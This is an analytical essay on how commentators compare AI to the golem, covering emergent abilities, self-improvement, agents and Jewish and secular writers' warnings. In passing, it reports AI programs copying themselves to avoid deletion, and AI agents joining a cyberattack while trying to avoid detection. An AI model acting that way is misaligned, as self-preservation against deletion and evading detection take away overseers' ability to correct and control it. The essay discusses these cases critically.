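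The complaint about bullying does not describe the critics well. Mitchell found it "strange and ironic", because many of them, Mitchell included, wanted the same transparency and accountability from technology companies that Murphy did. Booch criticised OpenAI for keeping its training data secret. Emily Bender, a University of Washington linguist who helped introduce the phrase "stochastic parrot", told Gizmodo (2023) that the industry "desperately needs" regulation, and asked who is accountable when ChatGPT puts out false information. Bender thinks that talk of a machine deciding things makes that question harder to ask, because it takes attention off the company. Meredith Broussard, a data journalism scholar at New York University, was kinder to Murphy, describing the affair as a lawmaker "learning in public" and saying there was nothing wrong with that.

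Murphy did not drop the subject. In June 2025 he published an essay that, according to Perrigo (2025) in *TIME100 AI 2025*, accused the leading AI companies of a "fraud" on the American people and of racing to release job-killing systems before their competitors. This is close to what Harris and Raskin had argued about races, and none of it depends on a program making its own decisions. Murphy has since joined Senator Brian Schatz in sponsoring a bill to undo a presidential order that discourages states from regulating AI, as announced in *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump's State AI Law Moratorium* (Office of Senator Chris Murphy).

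It is harder to tell how many other people believed the talk. The Center for Humane Technology reports 3.6 million views and says it has briefed governors and their offices, but neither shows what anyone believed afterward. A copy of the YouTube page preserves 20 viewers' comments, nearly all of them admiring. One person wrote, "I initially thought people were overly worried, but now I get it." A teacher was showing the video to middle-school classes, and someone else planned to take the material to a corporate board. Comments like these come from people who liked the video enough to write under it, so they are no guide to what other viewers thought. Only one of the 20 comments mentions a golem, in either spelling, and that comment is an index of the video's chapters.

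### Do abilities arrive suddenly?

Raskin told the audience that as models grow, they keep failing at arithmetic until "at some point, boom", they can do it, and that no one could predict when. The speakers had a much better source for this claim than for the one about chemistry. Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, wrote that nobody could predict an emergent ability by extending the trend from smaller models. They plotted accuracy against model size for a range of tasks, and on many of them accuracy stayed low and then rose sharply.

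*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025), a review by two complexity scientists and a neuroscientist, gives an example from another survey of this research, in which models had to add three-digit numbers. (Mitchell is the researcher who answered Murphy.) A model with six billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, got one per cent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got eight per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent.

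Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo of Stanford University challenged this kind of evidence on 28 April 2023, seven weeks after the talk. They argued that the jump comes from how researchers mark the answers. Sums are usually marked so that only a fully correct answer scores a point. *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, explains that an answer off by one digit therefore scores no better than one off by a billion digits. A smaller model might be getting steadily better at individual digits without scoring any points.

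A little arithmetic shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that an answer has three digits, and that a model gets each digit right with the same probability *p*, whatever happens with the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability *p* × *p* × *p*. To find the *p* behind each of the scores above, take the cube root:

| Parameters | Whole sums right | Implied chance of getting a digit right |
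| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 billion | 1% | about 22% |
| 13 billion | 8% | about 43% |
| 175 billion | 80% | about 93% |

The score for whole sums rises eightyfold, while the chance of getting a digit right rises about fourfold, in two steps that look fairly even. The per-digit figures are an illustration, not a measurement. Some of the sums have four-digit answers, and a model that fails to carry a one may get several digits wrong together. The example also has no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so its three points can't show whether a model with 50 billion would have scored 12 per cent or 60.

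Schaeffer's team looked at 29 ways of scoring models and found no sudden jumps under 25 of them. The other four were strict, like whole-sum marking. The team then applied strict scoring to image-processing programs, for which nobody had claimed emergent abilities, and produced apparent jumps there too, which shows that scoring alone can create a jump.

The result does not show that every jump is an illusion. Krakauer and colleagues note that other researchers have questioned how far it generalises. Someone who relies on a program for sums also wants the whole answer to be right, and for that person the larger model really can do something that the smaller one can't. Schaeffer and colleagues do undermine the claim that nobody could have seen the jump coming. Schaeffer told the Stanford institute that if a program as capable as a human ever emerges, "we should be able to see it coming", but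 this is true only if someone is measuring the right thing beforehand. Harris and Raskin were worried partly about abilities that nobody had thought to test for, and a smoother curve does not help anyone predict those.

The speakers could not have cited a paper that did not exist yet, but they made their evidence look broader than it was. After saying that nobody understood why these abilities appear, they quoted Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI work, so that the audience did not "have to take it on our faith". Dean is one of the Wei paper's 16 authors, and that paper was already on the speakers' list of sources.

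Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell object instead that the whole argument about jumps misuses the word "emergence". In physics and biology, the word refers to a system that people can describe in a new and much simpler way. For example, an engineer can predict what water will do from its pressure and flow, ignoring the individual molecules. A sudden change is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in this sense. A computer program may fail until its author adds the last line and then work perfectly, but nobody would call that emergence.

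They also distinguish two ways in which complex behaviour can arise. In a crystal, simple parts following simple rules produce the structure with little input from outside. A language model, like a brain or an economy, takes in a great deal of structure from outside, mostly from a vast amount of human writing. They would hardly call an ability emergent if extensive training had in effect programmed it into the model. Raskin's Persian example looks less mysterious in this light. He said of the model that began to answer questions in Persian, "No one knows why," but he had just mentioned that its training text contained many languages. The model's Persian came from that text, though how a model connects Persian text with a skill it was trained on in English is still a good question.

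To show real emergence, on this account, researchers would have to look inside a model and find a simplified internal description that it uses to do the task. The best-known candidate is a small model trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. It seems to have formed an internal representation of the board, though a later study concluded that this might be closer to a set of separate rules of thumb. Krakauer and colleagues find the evidence for emergence in language models suggestive but incomplete. Their definition is sensible for science but less useful to a regulator, who needs to know whether a model can do something dangerous and will not much care how it does it.

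### Does AI make stronger AI?

To support the claim that Gollems "can make themselves stronger", the speakers cited *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, a paper that Huang and other Google researchers posted in October 2022. The researchers gave a model with 540 billion parameters questions without the answers and had it write many worked solutions to each. They then found the most common final answer to each question, kept the solutions that led to it, and fine-tuned the model on those. For example, if 20 out of 32 solutions to a word problem ended in 18, those 20 would go into the new training data.

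The method works because there are many ways to get a problem wrong, so mistakes tend to differ and the most common answer is usually right. The model's score on a test of grade-school mathematics rose from 74.4 to 82.1 per cent without anyone giving it the correct answers.

The speakers were describing a real result, and the paper's title does include "self-improve". But Raskin described the method as a model that "figures out which ones actually make it better" and can go on doing so "auto-recursively". The experiment selected answers by whether they agreed with the model's other answers, so a model that made the same mistake most of the time would train itself to make it more often. The researchers chose the questions and ran the procedure, and a gain of eight points on a mathematics test did not show that the cycle could continue indefinitely. The claim that "AI makes stronger AI" was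 premature as a description of what AI could do in March 2023.

It is a better description of 2026. AI companies now use their own models to write code and help with research, so each generation of models helps develop the next.

This does not quite confirm the picture of a Gollem feeding itself, because it is the companies' researchers who are using AI models to develop better ones. Nor does it establish the "double exponential" that Raskin predicted. Something grows exponentially if it doubles at regular intervals, say every year. In a double exponential, the intervals keep shrinking. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next takes about seven, then about five, then about four. Progress that ran twice as fast in one period as in the period before could be the start of a double exponential, but it could also be a single speed-up that then levels off.

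### Do language models have goals?

"GPTs and other gollems", published by jd2504 in December 2023, objected to the monster on Harris's slide and its wish to "entangle" itself with society. More broadly, the essay presents a language model as a general-purpose tool, like a screwdriver or a fitted regression line: someone puts in a prompt and gets an output, and the tool has no stake in the result. A social media feed is different, because it keeps learning from what users do and its owner earns advertising money when they stay. A language model, jd2504 points out, does not use yesterday's prompts when it responds to new ones.

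Most of this was fair about the chatbots of 2023, except those sold as friends. Harris and Raskin had already pointed to Replika, a company that sells them, and predicted a "race to intimacy" in which companies would compete to be a user's closest companion. Such a company has good reason to keep its customers talking, even if it never shows them an advertisement. The model may have no goal of its own, but the company can train it to prolong conversations.

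The screwdriver comparison has held up less well. By 2026 companies were selling agents, which are language models that run in a loop. The user sets a task, and the model repeatedly chooses a step, carries it out with software tools and checks the result, until it completes the task or stops without finishing. An agent has to keep track of its aim, detect when something has gone wrong and try another way, which is most of what people mean when they say that somebody has a goal.

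A person still sets the goal, and a company's training shapes how the model pursues it. jd2504 could reply that a goal set by someone else is not the agent's own, and that is partly right, because an agent can work through an assigned task without any wish to entangle itself with society. But it can still do harm if its makers failed to block a harmful way of completing the task. The golem that flooded the kitchen before Passover had no aim except the one Pearl gave it.

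## What do Jewish writers warn of when they call a chatbot a golem?

In April 2023, the month the video of "The A.I. Dilemma" went online, Ben Shragge of the Hamilton Jewish News in Canada used Pearl's flooded kitchen to explain what was wrong with ChatGPT. Other Jewish writers took up the comparison over the next three years in community newspapers, journals and one book. Most of them warn that a chatbot follows orders without judgment, or that its makers could lose control of it. Two writers in late 2026 worried more that the makers would escape blame. Hardly any of these writers conclude that people should stop building such machines.

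### The servant without judgment

Shragge (2023), in *ChatGPT, the latest golem*, has the golem carry water until it bursts into the courtyard, and only then does the Maharal order it to stop. Shragge thinks ChatGPT can do "the white-collar equivalent of fetching water", such as drafting emails and debugging code, but that it takes commands at face value and needs just as much watching. He uses three Hebrew terms to explain what it lacks. Golems supposedly had some *da'at*, knowledge, but no *chokhmah*, wisdom, or *binah*, understanding. Shragge says the same of a chatbot, whose makers gave it "da'at, or data". (The two words are unrelated, but it's a good pun.)

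He warned that chatbots would flood the internet and "the minds of unstable individuals" with falsehoods, as Pearl's golem had flooded a kitchen. He had some evidence. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, had banned answers from ChatGPT because too many were wrong. Researchers at NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, had got ChatGPT to write false stories on controversial subjects 80 per cent of the time.

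These are good reasons to worry about misinformation, but neither is much like the story. Pearl got exactly what she asked for, and the mistake was in her request. The programmers wanted correct answers and got wrong ones, so the chatbot did not carry out their order. NewsGuard's testers asked for falsehoods and got them, when the chatbot should have refused.

Shragge takes his remedy from the letters on the golem's forehead. If chatbots "run amok", by which he means becoming tools for scams, propaganda, malware and misinformation, they should "be rendered met". He does not say who would do this, or how much misuse would be enough. NewsGuard's result suggests that some of this misuse was already possible when he wrote. He still thinks chatbots may be useful for office drudgery. He notes that a wise man made the golem for a noble task, while "an amoral Silicon Valley startup" made ChatGPT.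 That makes his remedy harder to rely on, because the startup is the one able to carry it out.

*AI and the Golem* (2025), an essay on the website of the Orthodox Jewish educational organisation Aish, compares the literal-minded golem with a well-known thought experiment about a machine told only to make as many paperclips as possible. The instruction leaves out when to stop and what else people value, so the machine turns the whole planet into paperclips. Pearl's order had the same gap, but her golem could only ruin a kitchen, and its master lived in the house and could stop it. To cause a catastrophe, the machine must both follow orders literally, like Pearl's golem, and be beyond its master's control, like the golem of Chelm.

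The essay likens two other golems to dangers of AI. It compares a golem that turns violent to an AI whose priorities drift from its makers', and a golem that keeps growing to programs that copy themselves onto new servers to avoid deletion. But by the essay's account, the programs in these studies copied themselves when someone had told them to preserve themselves. That makes them more like the water-carrier than the golem of Chelm, which grew without being ordered to.

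The essay credits Jewish folklore with identifying all these dangers centuries before anyone spoke of artificial intelligence. This is fair for the story of the golem that keeps growing but doubtful for the story of the golem that takes orders literally, which may be much more recent.

Moshe Kleiman made the point about literal orders more briefly in a reader comment on Aish's *Judaism & AI*, a book review from March 2025. He wrote that computers always do what we tell them to do, but don't always do what we want. That describes older software well, but Shragge's example of the wrong answers suggests that chatbots don't reliably do even what we tell them to do.

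### Rosen's model golem

The book under review was *Like Silicon from Clay*, by Michael Rosen, an attorney and writer in Israel and a fellow of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. Of these writers, Rosen makes the most use of the golem and is the most cheerful about it.

Michael Vigoda, who headed the Israeli justice ministry's experts on Jewish law, came to the subject through patent law. Stephen Thaler, an American engineer, was asking patent offices in several countries to recognise his machine DABUS as an inventor, and the director of Israel's patent office asked Vigoda's department for an opinion. Vigoda compared AI with the fruit, pigeons, honey, fish, servants, dividends and interest discussed in Jewish sources. He concluded that whoever makes an AI owns any invention attributed to it, and the office rejected the application.

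In *Autonomy, Automatons, Golems, and Dybbuks*, a 2023 essay for the journal Sources, Rosen thinks legend has more to offer than these legal analogies. He first sorts opinions about AI by whether they hold that the machines act independently of the people who make them, as "autonomists" believe, or only carry out what people put into them, as "automatoners" believe. He also sorts them by whether they consider this good news.

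Rosen then presents the golem as a model for a powerful machine that people can live with. In his version, the Maharal makes it to protect the Jews from the blood libel. It acts on its own once it has a command, and when inactive it lies in the synagogue attic, wrapped in a prayer shawl. Rosen adds conditions from medieval mystics. Abraham Abulafia, a thirteenth-century Spanish kabbalist, called anyone who made a golem to kill an enemy or for his own glory "wicked and a sinner". By analogy, Rosen argues, people who build AI should have good motives, keep it within limits and be ready to destroy it.

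Rosen uses the dybbuk, a spirit in Jewish folklore that possesses a living person, to warn of a different danger. He follows the psychologist Yoram Bilu, who argued from records of exorcisms that the ceremony let a community name forbidden desires, mostly sexual ones, and then drive them out in public. Rosen thinks AI brings out people's biases in a similar way, and that its makers should identify and remove those biases. He accepts that AI is, or soon will be, partly autonomous, but insists that people control the machines "as if they were automatons".

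Rosen gets this reassuring golem by joining the medieval ritual, with its purity rules, to the protector in Peretz's and Rosenberg's stories. He writes that medieval and early modern Jews imagined the golem as a saviour from persecution, which places that hero several centuries too early. He also says that AI scientists would recognise the medieval ritual as programming. The resemblance is partly the translator's doing, because in the English version Rosen quotes, the medieval commentator Eleazar of Worms tells the golem-maker to "program the alphabets".

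By the time of a launch event on 4 March 2025, which AEI's *Like Silicon from Clay* (2025) summarises, Rosen had added a third creature. The maggid is a benevolent spirit that inspires scholars. Joseph Karo, the sixteenth-century author of the standard code of Jewish law, wrote that one visited him at daybreak. Rosen (2025), in *Ancient Wisdom, Modern Tools*, an article that he adapted from the book, gives each school of opinion its own legend:

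| | Good news | Bad news |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machines act independently | Positive Autonomists: the golem that protects | Negative Autonomists: the golem that goes bad |
| Machines only extend people | Positive Automatoners: the maggid | Negative Automatoners: the dybbuk |

The golem appears in two versions, as it does in the stories, which is a problem for anyone who wants guidance from them. If the same clay can turn out either way, a company cannot tell from the legend which golem it is building, so a great deal depends on being able to switch it off.

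Rosen's proposals are friendly to the industry. He wants AI companies to adopt voluntary standards, and he thinks that many regulations would "unduly shackle the golem". He becomes suspicious when Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI lobby for more rules. He has a point, since a large company can afford licences and lawyers that a small competitor can't. But his evidence that voluntary standards could work consists largely of promises by OpenAI and Google, and it is hard to see why he trusts these when he is suspicious of such companies' lobbying.

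He also wants "some sort of kill switch". As a sign that one is coming, he quotes a February 2024 paper about special computer chips. The chips could report remotely whether their owner was running them legitimately, and could stop working if not. But in the passage he quotes, regulators would check the chips and disable them, which is a form of the government supervision he has just advised against.

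The Talmud's story poses the same problem for him. In the Sources essay, he reads it to mean that humans keep the authority to destroy the golem because they create it. But Rava made the man and Zeira destroyed him, apparently without consulting Rava. This is more like an inspector stepping in than a maker following a voluntary standard.

Reviewers found the scheme confusing. In Hudson Institute's *The Golem in the Machine*, a review for Commentary, the historian Arthur Herman, who is not Jewish, was "intrigued, but not convinced". Rosen ends by urging people to let their better angels overpower their darkest instincts, and Herman doubted that this was more insightful than the usual pronouncements at AI policy summits. He asked why Rosen relied on spirits and kabbalah instead of mainstream Jewish and Christian teaching, and why the book covered China so little. In Herman's own version, America's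 AI industry is the golem, waiting for the order to protect, and China is the dybbuk.

Tevi Troy, a former White House aide, was much more positive about AI in the Washington Free Beacon's *Will AI Be Our Golem or a Dybbuk?*, but he saw the dybbuk elsewhere, in "woke-directed AI". His example was the Google image generator that produced pictures of black Nazi soldiers. Writers seem able to fit the golem and the dybbuk to whatever politics they already hold.

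Herman also complained that Rosen's labels were confusingly similar, and placed Rosen among the Positive Automatoners. But according to Troy, Rosen writes in the book's conclusion that he is "most sympathetic to the Positive Autonomist viewpoint". Troy mistook the maggid for a human adviser who steers the dybbuk; in Rosen's account, the maggid is also a spirit.

### Words that start and stop things

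Dauber recommends no policy. He opens by proposing that "artificial", "intelligence" and "Jewish" add up to "golem", then immediately notes that *goylem* is a Yiddish insult for a stupid person. He decides that this doesn't matter much. Whether or not the golem can think, it is "something we can think with", a way of testing where intelligence and humanity begin and end.

Dauber draws his warning from Tzvi Ashkenazi's version of the Chelm story. He points out that a golem needs the name of God to live, and nobody can control that name, so the loss of control is there from the start and isn't exactly the result of a mistake in Rabbi Elijah's procedure. He compares it to wiring a modern motherboard into a Mac Classic, an Apple computer from the early 1990s, which might work for a while and then blow up.

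This view is darker than Shragge's or Rosen's, because neither close supervision nor pure motives would prevent the failure. The argument is weakest where it moves from the name of God, which is beyond human control by definition, to computing power. Computing power may be beyond control too, but someone would have to show it, and engineers keep many other powerful machines within limits.

Dauber finds the remedy in words as well. When the rabbi rubs out the aleph, the golem has to die, but a person who hears "drop dead" can carry on. He thinks this ability to sidestep words, reinterpret them and redraw definitions separates the controller from the controlled and is "the best (and only?) means" of dealing with our new creations. He doesn't explain how the head of an AI company or a legislator would use it. His idea works better as advice to chatbot users, who can choose not to treat a program's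 words as they would a friend's.

Dauber and Shragge look at the golem's obedience from opposite sides. Because the golem obeys, it floods Pearl's kitchen, but it also lets someone shut it down by erasing the writing on its forehead. A golem with enough judgment to notice that Pearl had plenty of water might also object to being erased.

Novelists have already written golems like that. A special issue on AI from Moment, an American Jewish magazine, speculated about how AI relates to the golem legends. It prompted Betsy Gomberg, who writes about Jewish books in Chicago, to ask ChatGPT for its view. The chatbot replied that a golem follows its creator's instructions "without the ability to learn from experiences", while AI learns from data and has some autonomy. Gomberg retorted in *Cognizant creations* that ChatGPT needed to read more golem stories.

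In the novels she recommends, golems learn, pass as human and seek romance. In Adam Mansbach's *The Golem of Brooklyn*, an art teacher makes one from stolen clay, using instructions he finds on the internet. The golem demands to know whom it must destroy, and a shop clerk shows it a video of white nationalists. Someone who knows golems mainly from these books could easily misread Shragge's comparison as a warning about a machine with plans of its own.

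### The rabbi behind the golem

The writers of late 2026 had a different worry. Joan Cwaik, an Argentine writer on technology who calls himself a barely observant Jew, went back to the oldest story in Perfil's *El golem no contestaba* (2026), "The golem did not answer". Rabbi Zeira could tell that he was facing a creature because it said nothing. A chatbot would give him a friendly, well-written reply, so his test no longer works, and Cwaik thinks the question that remains is whether something that speaks so well can still be nobody. (Mitch Marcus, an AI researcher, treats the golem's silence as a reason to reject the comparison altogether in Reconstructing Judaism's *ChatGPT Is the Opposite of the Golem*.)

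A few days before Cwaik's column appeared, Pope Leo XIV told a group of AI researchers that machines are tools, not persons, and warned that giving them rights or a legal identity could hide human responsibility. Cwaik agreed, and used the golem of Prague to explain why. When the golem runs wild and breaks whatever it finds, nobody thinks of putting it on trial. The rabbi is to blame, because he made it and did not switch it off in time.

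This was a current question in Argentina, where President Javier Milei wanted to give legal personality to companies run by AI. Cwaik concedes that the idea has a financial logic, since a company with assets can pay compensation. But he objects that it makes the programmers less visible and leaves the injured person arguing with something that cannot look them in the eye. He concludes that every golem has a rabbi behind it, and that the rabbi is the one to look for when something breaks.

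The principle is attractive, but a golem usually has one maker and a chatbot has thousands. Dave Moskovitz, a blogger in New Zealand, spreads responsibility much more widely. In *AI and Religion*, Moskovitz (2026) wrote that when an autonomous weapon running on Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, kills a person, "so do Elon and his shareholders". When ChatGPT advises a teenager to take her own life, he holds OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the company's employees responsible. He says people who train or prompt AI agents to hack a bank share the guilt too. This makes it hard for anyone to blame the machine, but if Altman and an OpenAI receptionist are both responsible for a death, a court still has to work out which of them to punish, and for what.

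Cwaik reads Zeira's order to the clay man as a lesson in responsibility, but the Talmud's story gives this reading little support, because nobody in it looks for the colleague who made the creature.

### When to reach for the eraser

Kwiatek takes the remedy from Rabbi Byron Sherwin, who thought the wisdom of golem-makers lay in "knowing when to stop". God stopped creating and rested on the seventh day, and in Kwiatek's version the golem runs wild on that same day because the Maharal has left it on. No other piece in this group has a story that fits its moral so well. Kwiatek doesn't say how a company would know when to stop, or whether it would dare to while its competitors carried on.

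A Progressive rabbi in Britain draws a plainer lesson from the golem in Jewish News' *Leap of faith*, that people should make sure they can turn AI off if it malfunctions. The rabbi doubts that anyone can stop or pause AI's development and welcomes it as an assistant, though not in prayer. Following the scholar Maya Barzilai, the rabbi notes that golems are not born and do not die, and asks how something that never dies could recite the mourners' prayer. The rabbi also suggests, half joking, that an AI trained only on Jewish texts might count as Jewish. The idea comes from Ashkenazi, who, before ruling against the golem, considered whether the works of the righteous are their offspring.

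The Aish essay focuses on what it describes as the most famous version of the story, in which the Maharal deactivates the golem and keeps it in an attic because it is too dangerous to use but he may need it again. This is an odd comparison for AI, which hundreds of millions of people were using when the essay appeared. The essay adds that few experts, if any, call for abandoning the technology, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of Rosen's Negative Autonomists, had published an article in Time in March 2023 under a headline that called for shutting it all down. The essay ends by arguing that AI is also a mirror, because it learns and communicates, and that people can use what they see in it to improve themselves.

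| Writer | What the golem does | Harm feared | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shragge | Carries water until the kitchen floods | A flood of lies | Erase the letter if it runs amok |
| Aish | Grows, turns violent or takes orders literally | Power without conscience | Treat AI as a mirror and improve ourselves |
| Rosen | Guards Prague, but can go bad | Loss of control, amplified bias | Voluntary standards and a kill switch |
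| Dauber | Outgrows its maker in Chelm | Power that nobody could control to begin with | Flexible interpretation |
| Perfil | Says nothing; later runs wild in Prague | Makers who hide behind the machine | Hold the maker responsible |
| Kwiatek | Stays switched on over the Sabbath | Unchecked power | Know when to stop |

All six accept that somebody will make the golem. Spencer Klavan, an editor at the Claremont Review of Books, argued in *AI and the Divine Test* (2025) that if the stories forbid anything, it is the attempt to fashion life. Rosen's book concludes that "There is nothing inherently wrong with deploying human creativity to fashion life." Klavan found this confusing, because the stories Rosen had collected end with the creature's destruction. In one version, the missing letter changes "the LORD God is truth" into "the LORD God is dead". Klavan takes this to mean that the maker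 has usurped the creator.

The older sources support both Klavan and Rosen. The medieval story in which a man begs Ben Sira never to repeat the experiment supports Klavan. The Talmud supports Rosen, since nobody in it reproaches Rava, and the two rabbis who create a calf every week eat it. Klavan does not ask for a ban on chatbots, since he doesn't believe that a program can come close to having an inner life. He fears that people will neglect their own inner lives. Rosen tells of a man of 92 who had ChatGPT write a love poem for his dying wife, and calls the technology miraculous. Klavan replies that people form their thoughts by putting them into words, so the man had let a program tell him how to think.

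The Jewish leaders who have tried hardest to keep AI out of their communities make a similar argument. In January 2026, a group of Haredi rabbis, who interpret Jewish law strictly, met in Lakewood, New Jersey, where they planned a communal fast against AI and discussed how to eliminate it from schools and homes. According to *The Jewish Case Against AI* (Byron, 2026), they believe that studying Torah requires *ameilut* (toil), which nobody can hand over to a machine. This objection would apply even to a golem that always worked as intended. Other Haredi groups mocked the attempted ban and said that AI had kosher uses.

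Some writers have grown impatient with the way Jews discuss AI. One in Jewish Vues is frustrated that so much of the discussion begins, and often ends, with a golem's status in Jewish law, but thinks the analogy points to something deeper. Hollander (2026), a rabbi, writes in *Jews are having the wrong conversation about artificial intelligence* that the conversation dwells on what it means to be human, and wants Jewish communities to take up safety and regulation. Hollander cites an incident in July 2026 in which 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents took part in a cyberattack on the software company Hugging Face and tried to avoid detection. An eraser or a kill switch only helps once somebody notices that something has gone wrong. In the legends, people notice easily because the water reaches the courtyard or the whole synagogue begins to sway.

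## How have secular essayists and newspapers used the golem?

"Can religion save us from artificial intelligence?", by Deborah Netburn in the Los Angeles Times, compared AI with the golem a few days before Harris and Raskin gave their talk. Singler (2023), one of the experts Netburn quoted, linked to the article on 6 March. Over the next three years, writers outside the Jewish press used the golem to mean language, a company's product, a military computer or modern technology as a whole. Some of these pieces rely on the legend for their argument, while others use the golem for little more than a title.

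### The golem and the genie

Netburn wanted to know what religious traditions had already worked out about nonhuman intelligences. In the passages quoted in Patheos' *Artificial Intelligence, the Golem, & the Genie*, Netburn uses the golem to stand for any artificial helper and keeps much of the legend, including the mud it is made from, the Prague golem's job of protecting Jews, and the rabbis' debates over whether a golem is a person and whether anyone may kill it.

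The moral comes from two people Netburn quotes. Nachson Goltz, a law professor in Australia, wrote that people may create artificial entities to help them but must keep control of them. Rabbi Eliezer Simcha Weiss, of the Chief Rabbinate Council of Israel, said that every golem story ends with the golem being destroyed or dismantled. He took this to teach that "anything man makes has to be controlled by man". Weiss is roughly right about the endings, but they don't show that the makers were in control. Rabbi Elijah of Chelm destroys his golem because he is losing control of it, and it crushes him.

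Netburn took the lesson about careless orders from a different creature, the djinn, a spirit of smokeless fire in Jewish and Muslim folklore and the origin of the wish-granting genie. Damien Williams, a philosopher at the University of North Carolina in Charlotte, told Netburn that genies grant wishes "to the fullest extent of their logical implications". Pearl's golem carried out her order for water in the same way.

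The Christian blogger who quoted all this at Patheos was interested in theology. Would a rational robot have a soul and need converting? The blogger thought that computers would never be conscious, and that words such as "memory" and "intelligence" are metaphors when people apply them to machines. Technology is therefore an extension of ourselves, and we have to control it. But the post ends with the thought that nobody can put the genie back into the bottle. That is gloomier than the golem stories, in which somebody does turn the creature back into clay, and it sits badly with the demand for control a few lines earlier. (GetReligion's *Thinking about AI and faith*, another response to Netburn, asked whether a computer can "get" what it means to be truly human.)

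Netburn called the golem an inspiration for Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*. The blogger called it the basis of the novel and the source of the name of Tolkien's Gollum. *Frankenstein* appeared in 1818, 16 years before the first known printed account of the Prague golem. Shelley could have known the Chelm story, which Grimm had already published, but that is a guess. In *The Hobbit*, Gollum is named for the swallowing noise he makes in his throat.

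### A word with a body

Harris's account of the golem mentions the clay but not the letters. In "The Cacophony", an essay from spring 2023, Sam Kriss focuses on the word instead. "A golem is simply a word, given form by clay", Kriss writes, and any word can be spoken, written down or made into a golem.

Kriss's essay opens with a version of the Prague legend in which the Maharal carves *emet*, "truth", into a golem's forehead. The golem drives off a mob, then starts crushing Jews in their houses. Older stories blame this kind of rampage on a forgetful rabbi. In Kriss's version, the golem does this because it embodies truth, and it is true that people tear down Jewish houses and crush Jews. "The technical term for this is misalignment," Kriss writes, using AI researchers' word for a system that pursues something other than what its makers intended.

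Kriss invents almost all the history that follows, but presents it as fact, with footnotes. The Maharal's disciples write a second golem for the astronomer Tycho Brahe, to clean up after his parties. They try to make it safe by making it specific, and choose the text "It is wonderful to have a clean and orderly home." But in kabbalah "order" can mean the chain of worlds through which the divine divides itself into lower and more separate forms, so the golem tears Brahe's rooms apart. The disciples start printing golems, then make a printing press that is itself a golem and needs nobody to run it. Golem-baked bread piles up in storehouses while the peasants starve. Misprinted golems form out of dust and horse manure. Finally, words everywhere take on a force of their own, and a peasant who remarks that the sun is hot feels flames all over his body and dies three days later. Kriss calls this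 disaster the Cacophony.

Kriss invented the Cacophony, Brahe's golem, and a footnote's claim that the CIA sent messages through the dead by Ouija board. These inventions are harder to spot because Kriss mixes them with facts. Brahe did have a metal nose and a tame elk. In another footnote, an archbishop tries to order an army of golems made from Calvin's theology, and the real archbishop did fight a war over Cologne. Kriss also quotes Microsoft's Bing chatbot telling a journalist that it loved him, which happened in February 2023.

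The made-up history supports an argument about chatbots. Kriss thinks it is a mistake to ask whether they are sentient, because the only conscious thing in the universe is language, which thinks through people and can just as well think through silicon. On this view, chatbots "are speaking that happens through a computer". If an AI is language itself, rather than a machine that uses language, its malice can go wherever words go instead of staying in the machine. The press that prints its own golems is a fair caricature of programs that can fill the internet with text faster than anyone can read it. One junk golem in the essay may be a pop music trivia quiz, like those Microsoft suggested people ask Bing to write.

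Kriss offers no evidence that language is conscious, but the worry doesn't depend on it, because a false story does harm outside the computer as soon as somebody believes it, whatever produced it. Kriss is also too quick to dismiss the fear that a superhuman AI might kill everyone. Kriss argues that power stations would then fail within days and the servers would stop, but this only applies to a machine that acts before securing its electricity.

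In Kriss's invented tradition, the Maharal made one last golem, from all the letters of the Torah, to stop the Cacophony, but nobody knows whether that is what ended it. The story does not end with anyone erasing a golem, and Kriss doubts that people ever had control over language to win back.

### Naming the owner

In the book chapter *Altman's Golem*, Laywine and Simon (2026) propose calling ChatGPT "Altman's Golem," after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to stress that its creators have a duty to limit the harm it might do. They treat the golem as a historical forerunner of the chatbot and trace a line from the rabbi of Prague through Norbert Wiener to Altman. As they read the legend, people made golems to serve and protect, but the golems, acting autonomously, often hurt the people they were supposed to help.

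The name implies a maker, whom Harris's summary left out. The legend is less useful for explaining the other half of their subject, the "arms race" in which technology companies rush out rival systems, because the Maharal has no competitor pressuring him to skip safety checks.

Laywine and Simon fear that ChatGPT will spread stereotypes and help to erase cultures, because it is bad at humour that belongs to a particular culture and at dealing with people who have several overlapping identities. Rava's silent man, who gave himself away by being unable to hold a conversation, would suit this concern better than a golem that smashes houses. In York University's *Experimenting with generative AI to kibbitz and futz towards more inclusive futures* (2025), Ashkenazi Jewish researchers examined chatbots using a different part of their heritage, *kibbitzing*, a Yiddish word for talk that is somewhere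 between joking, arguing and swapping ideas. They contrasted its messiness with a chatbot's scripted questions and answers.

### The warnings of autumn 2026

In September 2026 researchers at Google and Anthropic warned that AI could kill humanity and asked for limits on it. President Trump dismissed the warning as a hoax, according to Geekweek's *AI może zgotować koniec ludzkości*. OpenAI and Anthropic were also signalling that it was time to slow down, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Forget robots*. Columnists compared the news to old stories. Frampton (2026) used Pandora's box in *Ignoring AI warning could be the death of us all*, and several writers in central Europe and Russia used the golem.

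Zsuzsa Szentgyörgyi's column *Megállítható-e a Gólem?* ("Can the Golem be stopped?") appeared in the Hungarian daily Népszava on 26 September 2026. Szentgyörgyi was alarmed because the warnings came from leading scientists and the heads of the largest AI companies, whom nobody could dismiss as dreamers. Szentgyörgyi brings the golem into the argument only at the end and relies mostly on another Czech story, Karel Čapek's novel *War with the Newts* (1936), in which clever people beg the world to stop developing its hard-working salamanders and nobody listens because the salamanders are too profitable. Szentgyörgyi sees the same thing in the new data centres, which cover hundreds of hectares and have their own gas power stations because the grid can't supply them.

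Szentgyörgyi anticipates the optimist's reply that people once feared trains too, and put a man with a red flag in front of them. The columnist concedes that rules now make such machines safe, but argues that history shows nobody can restrain the pursuit of profit and power. These two points are in tension, since railway companies also wanted profits.

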